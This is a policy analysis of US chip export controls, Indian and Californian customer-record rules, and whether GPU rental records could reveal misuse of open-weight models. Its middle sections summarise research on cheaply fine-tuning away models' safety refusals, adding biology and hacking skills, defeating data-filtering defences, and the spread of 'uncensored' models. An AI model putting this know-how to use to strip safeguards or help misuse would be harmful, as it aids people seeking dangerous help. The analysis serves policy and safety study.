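BIS can also notify a particular company in writing that it needs a licence because of the risk that a shipment will be put to a prohibited use. BIS can therefore act on intelligence about one data centre without waiting for the operator to report anything.

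### Customers who were already there

Chips that a data centre imported legally can become subject to the rule later. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, which needs a licence even if the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner. A Malaysian operator that bought 5,000 GPUs for local customers would therefore need a licence before renting 1,000 of them to a company from Beijing.

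The rule treats existing business more strictly than usual. A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of November 19 to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that the deadline is February 17, 2027, and stresses that a pending application will not be enough. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule does not define "significant volume", although WilmerHale thinks BIS had the 12 million threshold in mind.

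Companies have 60 days to comment, but they must comply in the meantime. Morrison Foerster gives the comment deadline as January 19, 2027, while Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives January 18. The 18th is a federal holiday, which probably explains the difference.

BIS has also reinterpreted its October 2023 controls on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says that they always covered exports on such a company's behalf as well as deliveries to it, for instance where the company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than half of the total computing power. BIS advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable". *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks the idea that a prohibition had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing. This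 somewhat overstates BIS's position, because a foreign data centre that sold a fifth of its computing power to Chinese companies and the rest to others would not have crossed the 50 percent line. But the complaint is fair for a data centre built largely to serve one Chinese company, because the data centre's lawyers could have read the regulations and published opinions and reasonably concluded that the business was legal.

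### Whether BIS can regulate a rental

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing capacity is a service, and BIS had told companies for years that its regulations did not cover it. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the agency has authority for every part of the new rule. It also notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended the 2018 Act to remote access through cloud computing. By supporting the bill, BIS seems to have conceded that it lacked this power.

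BIS can reasonably defend its authority for most of the rule. Export law has long let it require a licence based on what the buyer will do with the goods, as section 744.24 does. The licence requirement applies to the chip, and renting to a restricted company is one of the uses that trigger it. BIS describes the new control as a "logical extension" of the existing ones. Support for the bill doesn't prove much against this authority, since agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already have.

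The argument gets weaker as the rule moves away from shipments. Treating a change of use as a transfer is a stretch when the machine never moves, though the regulations already defined transfers to include a change of end use. The 90-day provision is even harder to defend. It requires a data centre to get a licence to continue a service it already provides, though it is neither receiving nor moving any hardware. WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The provision is backed by the threat of future export restrictions, which suggests that BIS may be relying less on its power over the service than on the data centre's need to buy more chips. Companies challenging the rule in court would also have to contend with the 2018 Act, which exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on review of federal agencies.

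Congress could settle the matter, but the Remote Access Security Act was not law as of November 18, 2026, according to WilmerHale. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scandal over Nvidia's links to a customer suspected of supplying China had prompted a push for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill. Democrats will control both houses from January, and their incoming chairs have promised to investigate Nvidia and its chips. A statute would give the November rule a firmer legal basis, but it would address China's access to computing power. None of these measures is meant to identify who modifies open-weight models.

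### Customer records in India and California

India already has a rule much closer to the 2024 proposal, and California nearly adopted a rule aimed at the largest computing customers. The table compares both with the American federal measures.

| Measure | Status | Who holds the record | Would a one-GPU renter appear in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, 2024 | Not final when Biden left office; no force unless completed | The American provider, for at least two years | Yes, if foreign |
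| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 | Mainly exporters and licence holders | No |
| Licences for chips to China, January 2026 | In force | The buyer in China or Macau | Perhaps, as a name to screen |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | In force; open for comment until January 2027 | Chip suppliers, on the data centre's customer checks | Perhaps, as an answer about ownership |
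| India's CERT-In directions, 2022 | In force since 2022 | The provider, for at least five years after the customer leaves | Yes |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Vetoed | The operator of a very large cluster | No |

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued its directions in April 2022. They apply to data centres, cloud companies, and providers of virtual servers and virtual private networks (VPNs). Providers must record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, the dates of hire, and the internet addresses they assigned. They must also record the email address and internet address the customer signed up with, the time of sign-up, the purpose of the rental and the customer's ownership pattern. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The directions also require companies to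 keep system logs for 180 days.

The Indian directions have no size threshold and no exemption for Indians. Someone who rents one GPU in Mumbai for an evening should leave a fuller record than the São Paulo customer would have left under the American proposal, and the provider must keep it for more than twice as long. But the record does not include the model or the data, and the stated purpose is whatever the customer chose to write. Several VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and Surfshark, removed their servers from India in 2022 rather than keep the user records the directions required. GPU rental firms would have less reason to leave because, unlike VPN companies, they don't sell privacy, but some of their customers might leave.

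California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, mainly concerned developers of the largest AI models, but one section covered operators of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, the same figure as in Biden's order. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and what it was doing, and keep the internet addresses from which it logged in. Training a covered model meant using more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning an existing covered model counted only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost at least $10 million. A customer renting a single GPU would have fallen far below these thresholds.

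Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

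## How much computing it takes to remove safeguards

SB 1047 would have counted a fine-tune only if it cost at least $10 million. Researchers have removed refusals from open-weight models with a few dollars of computing, and in one case for free. Giving a model dangerous skills it lacks is a separate task that costs far more, and the best study of it suggests that the extra spending may achieve little.

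### Removing refusals

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, which had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral's Mixtral. They used one GPU and a budget of under $200, which covered both the rental and the production of training data. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, while the modified version refused 5. The modified version also scored a point higher than the original on two standard tests of general ability, so losing its refusals had not noticeably damaged it.

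By the following July the computing had become much cheaper. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the safeguards from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes on one Nvidia A100 GPU, for less than $2.50. The 8-billion version took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Newer methods cut these times to 30 minutes for the larger model and one minute for the smaller. He also modified the smaller model in half an hour on a free GPU in Google Colab, a service that runs people's code in a browser. Google may have kept some record of that session, but it did not need a payment card from him.

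Volkov's prices cover only the GPU, because he reused training data from earlier projects, so they are not directly comparable with the $200 figure from 2023. He measured the modified models' refusal rates and their scores on ordinary exam questions more carefully than the quality of their harmful answers, which he judged reasonable "to the naked eye". The fall in computing time is still hard to dispute. He estimates that the job took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

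One of the methods he evaluated involved no training. Commerce's 2024 definition of training required a model to learn from data, so it might not have covered this method however low the threshold. The method also doesn't create the extra work for a chip that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses to detect training.

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) reports weakening refusals in newer models at a cost of about $9 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and $25 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. In both cases the training data cost more than the training itself, which came to $4 and $9. The weakened models were meant for use in other experiments, so these prices may not cover the near-total removal that Lermen and colleagues achieved. They do suggest that the job is still inexpensive for newer or larger models.

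The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, but skill matters less once someone else has removed them. Volkov's changes fitted in a file of under 100 megabytes, which anyone could add to their own copy of Llama 3, and he notes that a good modified version of the 70-billion-parameter model was publicly available 20 days after Meta released the original. People who download such a version use no computing to remove safeguards, so even if a thousand people download it, rental records could show at most one customer modifying the model.

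Some models have few safeguards to remove. According to the news site Forkast, a 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 found that the model helped with offensive hacking tasks "without pushback". Someone who wanted that kind of help would have had no reason to modify it.

Shaping a model's behaviour takes far more computing than removing its safeguards. *EngGPT2* (2026), which documents the training of an ordinary open model, reports about 4,000 GPU-hours for the stages after pre-training, including fine-tuning and alignment. That comes to roughly €8,000 at its assumed rate of €2 per GPU-hour. Volkov's 45 minutes is less than a five-thousandth of that GPU time, though the comparison is rough because not all of the 4,000 hours went on safety.

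### Adding dangerous skill

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) tried to estimate how much dangerous skill an attacker could add once the model had stopped refusing. They trained gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost no unsafe requests, without reducing its general ability. Then they trained it further to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

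For biology, they collected specialist questions and answers, built exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols, and trained the model to use a web browser. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 puzzles from security competitions. They used OpenAI's own training software and assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of "7 figures USD", which does not measure what their own runs cost.

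The biology scores rose substantially, but much of the rise came from the model no longer refusing to answer. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored about zero because it declined to answer, while the modified model beat the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. The modified model still did worse than the experts at correcting faulty protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological risk, which roughly means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. SecureBio, an outside non-profit, found in its own tests that the modified model was about level with o3, and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 when both could browse the web.

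Extra training barely improved the model's hacking ability. Its scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it failed every exercise in simulated company networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches, which training on security puzzles did not fix.

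OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release, and it concluded that release was acceptable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached High. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and that a better-equipped attacker might get further. They did not give rival open models the same extra training, so the study provides little evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do with DeepSeek's R1. Their result is now more than a year old, and they warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach High.

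Later evidence of the same kind is scarce. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tests of what happens when someone tampers with them. In hacking tests from the 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in in 41 attempts, whereas the most capable models did so in about 20 of 41 on average. These results don't show how much further training could improve K3's hacking ability.

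Training a model to gain new skills would leave a far larger rental record than removing its safeguards. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours, or about 750 GPUs running for four weeks. A customer renting that many would probably have to sign a contract that identified it. Removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model might leave a single billing entry for one hour.

But the larger rental record would be hard to interpret. Wallace and colleagues note that dangerous capability could arise as a by-product of training a model for general science or cybersecurity, and a biotechnology company doing that training would rent the same machines for as many weeks. If their findings hold for other models, an attacker may also have little reason to rent that much computing, because most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, which leaves a smaller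 rental record.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers could change this by building safeguards that take a great deal of computing to undo. The most promising attempt has been to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has to teach the model the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats. The strictest version of the filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the training compute and did not noticeably harm the models' general abilities.

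They then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of science that had been filtered out. This took 10,000 steps, each of which updates the model's parameters once, and about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs. The filtered models still knew much less than an unfiltered one, so restoring the knowledge this way would take more than 34 GPU-hours, which would cost about €70 at EngGPT2's rate. The experiment ended before finding the full amount. Attackers had usually broken earlier defences, which developers add after pre-training, within several hundred steps.

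O'Brien and colleagues describe limits to how much filtering can hinder an attacker. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a search tool. None of their defences held when the attacker both trained the model and supplied the relevant text. Filtering also doesn't protect a model's refusals. A model that knows little virology can lose them with as little computing as any other, and will then help with whatever it does know. Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI halved the amount of material from several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores.

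In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* directly challenged the main result. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues took two of the same models, one filtered and one not, and trained both for only 293 steps. Before training the filtered model, they applied a quick preparatory step that needed no extra training or data. It then scored 69.3 percent on the biology questions it had trained on. The unfiltered model scored 68.9 percent, and the filtered model without the preparation scored 58.5 percent. They conclude that filtering may offer little or no protection against tampering.

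That claim goes somewhat further than their numbers support. On questions kept out of the training, the prepared model scored 54 percent and the unfiltered one 60, so the gap shrank from about 15 points to 6. They ran each test only three times, and the results varied by several points, so the remaining gap could be chance or a real effect of filtering. They also trained for far fewer steps than O'Brien and colleagues, and on different material. Their result does undermine the idea that the GPU-hours an attack took in one experiment are the minimum the next attacker will need, since there may be a more efficient method that nobody has tried yet.

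Defences added after pre-training have done worse. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and Tseng, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. The defences largely failed once the researchers varied the settings of each attack. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but others have broken the best of these with as few as ten training examples. It also notes that proposed safeguards with mathematical guarantees have not yet worked on a frontier-size model.

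Even a safeguard that works may add little to an attacker's GPU rental record. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* observes that a model may resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but that those steps take minutes and cost tens of dollars. No safeguard could force an attacker to use more computing than it would take to train the model again. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, that was about 15,600 GPU-hours and 3.1 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/3,000 of the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's order. An attacker would come near 10²⁶ only if a safeguard forced them to repeat most of the pre-training of a very large model.

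### A worked example

The number of operations needed to train a model is approximately six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Two of the six are for the first pass through the model and four for the backward pass. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels, this gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

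A GPU sustaining 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take 14,000 seconds, a little under four hours. The total number of operations is about 24 million times smaller than 10²⁶. The table applies the same formula to other cases. The time on eight GPUs assumes the work is split perfectly among them, which never quite happens.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | One GPU | Eight GPUs | Times below 10²⁶ |
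|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 27 minutes | 3 minutes | 210 million |
| 70 billion | 1 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 23 minutes | 3 minutes | 240 million |
| 70 billion | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.9 hours | 29 minutes | 24 million |
| 70 billion | 305 million | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 5 days | 15 hours | 780,000 |
| 2.8 trillion | 10 million | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 6.5 days | 19 hours | 600,000 |

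The fourth row assumes the same amount of text as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, but a model ten times as large. The last row uses Forkast's figure of 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, which overstates the computation needed because K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token. For a model that large, the memory needed to load it is likely to be a greater obstacle than the number of operations.

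Actual speeds vary widely. O'Brien and colleagues measured 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each H100 during pre-training, and at that speed the 70-billion-parameter example would take about two hours. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports about 4 × 10¹⁴ on Nvidia's GH200, or roughly three hours. Small, irregular jobs often run much less efficiently. The totals in *EngGPT2* for work after pre-training imply an average of only about 2.5 × 10¹³ per GPU, which would stretch the example to two days. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their pre-training used about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. By the formula, their 305-million-token attack should have taken 12 hours on one GPU at the example's speed, but it took 34 GPU-hours.

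An A100 can perform at most 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so Volkov's 45-minute run on a 70-billion-parameter model used at most about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, a fifth of the figure in the example. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the total would still be millions of times below the threshold.

Fine-tuning a model to add skills also uses less computing than the thresholds. At the example's speed, the 500,000 GPU-hours that $1 million would buy amount to about 5 × 10²³ operations, or about 1/200 of the 10²⁶ threshold. Just under $10 million would buy about ten times as many operations, still fewer than the 3 × 10²⁵ at which California would have started to count a fine-tune.

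### One server and the 750-GPU trigger

Cloud companies commonly rent out GPUs in servers of eight. A customer would need 95 eight-H100 servers to pass the roughly 758 H100s that trigger the November 2026 rule. One server could finish the 70-billion-parameter example in about half an hour and repeat the job nearly 350 times in a week, with a different model each time. It would have to run for about 1,300 years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

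Removing the safeguards needs only one GPU for four hours, so even a single-server trigger would not catch it. The million-dollar effort to add skill could pass the existing trigger only if the attacker was a Chinese or other restricted company and used about 760 GPUs at once.

Ordinary research can easily use more GPU time than removing a model's refusals. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes safety experiments that trained models to recognise unsafe requests. The experiments used 109 GPU-hours on rented RTX 4090s, a graphics card sold to gamers, and cost $88.60 including setup and downloads. That is about 28 times the GPU time in the 70-billion-parameter example, so a provider that looked for suspicious customers by the size of their bills would flag the safety researchers before the person removing refusals.

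## Modifying and running models without a covered provider

A cloud company can examine billing records only for its own customers. If Commerce had completed its 2024 proposal, the covered providers would have been American companies that rent out machines. A person who wanted answers from an open-weight model without its safeguards could still get the weights, modify them if necessary, and run the model without dealing with a covered provider. They could download the weights from a hosting site, which stores files. They could then modify and run the model on their own computer, on a university or workplace machine, on a foreign company's servers, or through a type of hosted service that the proposal's definition probably left out.

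### Running a model at home

Memory usually decides which models a home computer can run. A slow chip makes the user wait, but a model that does not fit in memory hardly runs at all. The weights take up roughly

bytes of memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Many developers publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization rounds each parameter to fewer bits, often four, which shrinks the file but reduces accuracy somewhat. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, surveyed modified models on Hugging Face and found that the most common size was 8.1 billion parameters and the most common storage requirement was 15.8 GB. That is close to the 16.2 GB calculated for a model of that size at 16 bits.

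The computer also needs working memory for the conversation, which the table leaves out. This memory grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once.

| Parameters | Example | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware that could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Llama 3 8B | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 32 billion | Qwen3 32B | 64 GB | 16 GB | One gaming GPU with 24 or 32 GB |
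| 70 billion | Llama 3 70B | 140 GB | 35 GB | Two such GPUs, or a desktop with 64 GB of shared memory |
| 120 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 240 GB | 60 GB | A small workstation with 128 GB of shared memory |
| 1 trillion | | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with eight H100s (640 GB) |
| 2.8 trillion | Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Three such servers |

Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, and the research group Epoch AI put its price at under $2,500 in August 2025. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop machine with 128 GB shared by its processor and GPU, cost $3,999 at its launch that October. Apple charged $9,499 for a Mac Studio with 512 GB when it introduced the machine in March 2025. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter would fit on that Mac Studio but leave almost nothing for working memory. Memory has become more expensive since these 2025 prices.

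People can also run a model that is too big for their graphics card. More than half of the modified models in Sokhansanj's survey used a file format that lets a computer divide the work between the card and its ordinary memory. The answers come more slowly, which matters much less to one person at home than to a business with customers waiting.

Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR in May 2026 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*) that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 could now remove a model's refusals. His company sells protection against such models, but the arithmetic supports his claim for small ones. Fine-tuning generally needs more memory than inference, though Sokhansanj cites a study in which researchers removed most of Llama 2's refusals in about an hour on a consumer graphics card.

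### How far home computers trail the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single RTX 5090 matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters, released that July, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. GPT-5, released about a week after the Qwen model, scored 69. Epoch AI cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

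Epoch AI has since updated its estimates for open-weight models of all sizes, but not the one for home hardware. It found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in hacking ability was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's work up to late 2026. Models that run on a home computer can't be better than the best open model, so their lag should be at least four months. That lag may well exceed the 2025 estimate, because some of the leading open models now have trillions of parameters and don't fit on any gaming card.

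If the 2025 estimate still holds, someone with a good gaming graphics card in November 2026 can run a model about as capable as the best ones from some time between November 2025 and May 2026. For misuse, how capable the model is matters more than how far it trails the best ones. A model that could help with a particular crime when it came out can still help anyone who saved a copy, even after better models appear.

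### Models that someone else has already modified

Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one. Three studies have counted these models on Hugging Face, where each model normally has its own repository (a folder of files).

Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of Hugging Face repositories for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". By September 9, 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories belonging to 1,303 accounts. Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads of them, but had no figures for about a tenth of the repositories. He tested 20 of the models on 50 unsafe requests, and they complied with 80 percent on average, compared with 19.2 percent for unmodified models. Some of his search words, such as "roleplay", would also pick up models made for fiction rather than to remove refusals.

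Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models by tracing links between models and datasets. For example, a model probably lacks safeguards if its maker says it was trained on a dataset of harmful answers, even if its description doesn't mention safeguards. They labelled some models and datasets themselves, then used a program to extend the labels along such links through 17,104 models. All 84 of the identified models that they checked at random were uncensored. But they counted any model without safeguards, including some that never had any. Their most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer published without moderation mechanisms. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many models people have stripped of safeguards.

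The most recent count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It combines keyword searches with a full reading of the pages of 15 prolific producers. An AI model sorted the 17,727 results and identified 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies. Other accounts made most of the copies so that the models would run on ordinary computers. Nobody checked the sorting against human judgement, and the study gives no download totals.

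| Study | Period covered | Modified models found | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | 11,598, including some that never had safeguards | 25 models with over 1 million each |
| Sokhansanj | To September 9, 2025 | 8,608 repositories | 43.1 million |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies | Not given |

10a Labs found that people published about 89 original modified models per month before November 2025 and about 338 per month afterwards, when a free tool had reduced the work to one command. In May 2026 NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024.

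These figures suggest that the people who modify models are a small fraction of those who use them. Sokhansanj's total averages about 5,500 downloads per repository with a known count, although 20 accounts received 86 percent of the downloads and a typical repository had far fewer. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, so the number of people behind these downloads is unknown. Someone who rents a fresh machine each time may download the same model each time, while someone at home downloads it once and keeps it. Even if only one download in a hundred represented a separate person, repositories would average about 55 users each.

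The whole collection had about as many downloads as one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (38.4 million). Modified models are easy to get but seem to account for a modest part of open-weight use.

The YouTuber PewDiePie published Ajax, a modified version of a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, for people to run at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, it would take up about 4.5 GB. He said he had kept some limits, such as on harming other people. OpenAI banned him twice while he was making it, at least once for training on its models' answers. Alibaba had no comparable way to notice that he was modifying its Qwen model after he downloaded it.

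Removing a repository has limited effect. One account in 10a Labs' data published 936 compressed copies before its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face, but other accounts still offer copies. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

### Sellers outside the American rules

Some people will still need to rent GPUs, and they have many sellers to choose from. The 2024 proposal did not cover foreign companies or American companies' foreign subsidiaries unless they resold American capacity. Both bill their customers and so hold some records, but an American investigator would generally need another government's help to get them. Foreign providers don't always know less about their customers than American ones do, as India's rules show.

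The American draft rule made no provision for rental marketplaces such as Vast.ai, which ask renters for little more than an email address and some credit. The renter, the marketplace and the owner of the machine may be in three different countries.

Hosted services sell access to modified models to customers who need no hardware or technical skill, and these services seem to have become more common. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 offered by OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. Since then, SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* has described a company that sells access to a modified version of GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, through a web page or an API. Its co-founder says that defenders need such models to imitate attackers. The company lets customers add their own limits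 and is working on preventing violence, but it has not yet introduced robust identity checks.

10a Labs describes another company that commissioned a modified model with 24 billion parameters and charges $0.20 per million tokens of input, or about seven novels' worth. A customer of such a service could spend less than a dollar. The service may store what the customer asked. If the service rents its GPUs, the cloud provider's record will contain the service's name but not its customers' names.

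### When renting still makes sense

A person without a suitable computer has a good reason to rent a GPU. The price of an RTX 5090 in 2025 would cover 1,250 hours of rental at $2 an hour, so buying a card for occasional use makes little sense unless the buyer also plays games. Sokhansanj rented a single GPU from Lambda, an American provider, to test his 20 modified models, and Lambda's billing record would look the same if he had used them for fraud.

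Most people can't afford to buy the hardware to run the largest models, so they would have to rent it. Kimi K3 at 4 bits would fit on three servers, which would cost about $800,000 at the average price in the alleged Thai order, some $267,000 each. Renting them for an afternoon would cost a few hundred dollars. The dangerous abilities that worry governments most are likely to appear in large models first. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned unreleased security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. That much inference would be slow on one home machine, although a hosted service could supply it without the customer renting a GPU.

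Anyone who serves many users also needs more than a gaming card. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites running on uncensored models, one of which reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. The operator of such a site has to keep machines running all day and would often find it easier to rent them. Rental records are most useful here, because a single file could lead to a business whose own records cover thousands of people. Someone spending a million dollars on fine-tuning to add new skills to a model would usually rent too.

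### How much stays visible

None of the three studies recorded where people run the models they download, so any figure for the visible share of users is a guess. The guess is easier to examine as a product of three fractions. The first is the share of users of modified models who do not use their own hardware. The second is the share of those people who rent a machine themselves instead of using a hosted service. The third is the share of those renters who are foreign customers of a non-exempt American provider, the only customers on whom the 2024 draft clearly required a file.

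| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use their own hardware | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Of those, rent a machine themselves | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Of those, foreign customers of a covered provider | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Visible share of users | 0.15% | 2.4% | 18% |

The percentages in the first three rows are assumptions, and the results differ by a factor of 120. There is some evidence for the first row. The most common models are small, and more than half of those in Sokhansanj's survey came in the format made for home computers. 10a Labs found 1,643 public applications that use modified models, and 43 percent of them mention a popular program for running models on the user's own computer. However, Sokhansanj found that people downloaded uncompressed versions most. This could mean that more of them use data-centre hardware than the number of compressed copies suggests, or that automated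 systems download the same files repeatedly.

If a stricter rule made every provider in the world identify every customer, the third fraction would be 100 percent, but the middle estimate of the product would rise only to 8 percent. The other 92 percent would be using their own computers or a hosted service.

Measured by computing power, the visible share would be larger, possibly most of it, because a few services and users of very large models consume far more than thousands of people at home. Neither measure shows how much of the harm would be visible. NPR reports that an individual in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI, which could have run on a laptop, to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. The claim came to light because the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, was monitoring extremists' conversations.

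People who publish modified models are easier to see, whatever hardware they use, because their accounts are public. An account name alone does not establish who is behind it. Sokhansanj tentatively matched one prolific account to a person through British company records, but he notes that people in the open-source community can choose whether to identify themselves. The counts do not include anyone who modifies a model and keeps it private.

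### Records of hardware purchases

If so much of this activity takes place on hardware people own, a government might consider recording who buys GPUs. The US government already partly does this for large purchases, through sellers' export checks and the monthly reports to BIS under the November 2026 rule. Someone buying three servers to run Kimi K3 at the office would be dealing with a seller that is used to asking customers questions.

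The approach works much less well for gaming cards. Shops sell millions of them a year, nearly all to people who want to play games or edit video, and the sales records would not show what buyers later ran. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published modified models over more than two years. A list of everyone who had bought a capable card would be thousands of times longer, and it would still miss many of the people behind those accounts, because a small model also runs on a laptop or a Mac bought for other reasons. People also resell cards, and the shop would have only the first buyer's name. A list started next year would also miss the cards and laptops people already own.

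Such a list could help investigators who already suspected someone, since a receipt could show that the person owned a machine able to run a certain model. But investigators with enough evidence to get the receipt could probably also get a warrant for the machine, which might still contain the model and the person's conversations with it.

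## What rental records could show a government about misuse

An official can conclude from a rental record that someone misused an open-weight model only if the work ran on a covered provider's machine and the record names the person who did it. The provider must also be able to tell that work apart from everything else its customers do, and someone must be able to infer what the person wanted the model for.

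Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 percent of jobs that modify or run open-weight models take place on covered providers, that the rental record has the right person's name in 80 percent of those cases, and that the provider recognises the type of work in half of those. The government would then have a recognised job with the right name attached in 12 percent of cases (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12), but it would still not know the job's purpose.

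Different uses of the records depend on different links:

| What the government wants to do | Covered provider | Right name | Recognised work | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find unknown offenders (screening) | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Check one suspect (lookup) | Needed | Needed | Useful | Often known from other evidence |
| Measure trends | Needed, at a steady share | Not needed | Needed | Needed for misuse, not for use in general |

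### Why people remove refusals

Fine-tuning is common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, attributes 21 percent of downloads to fine-tuned models. Removing a model's refusals is a small part of fine-tuning and is usually lawful. American federal law does not appear to forbid it, though using the modified model to commit a crime is illegal.

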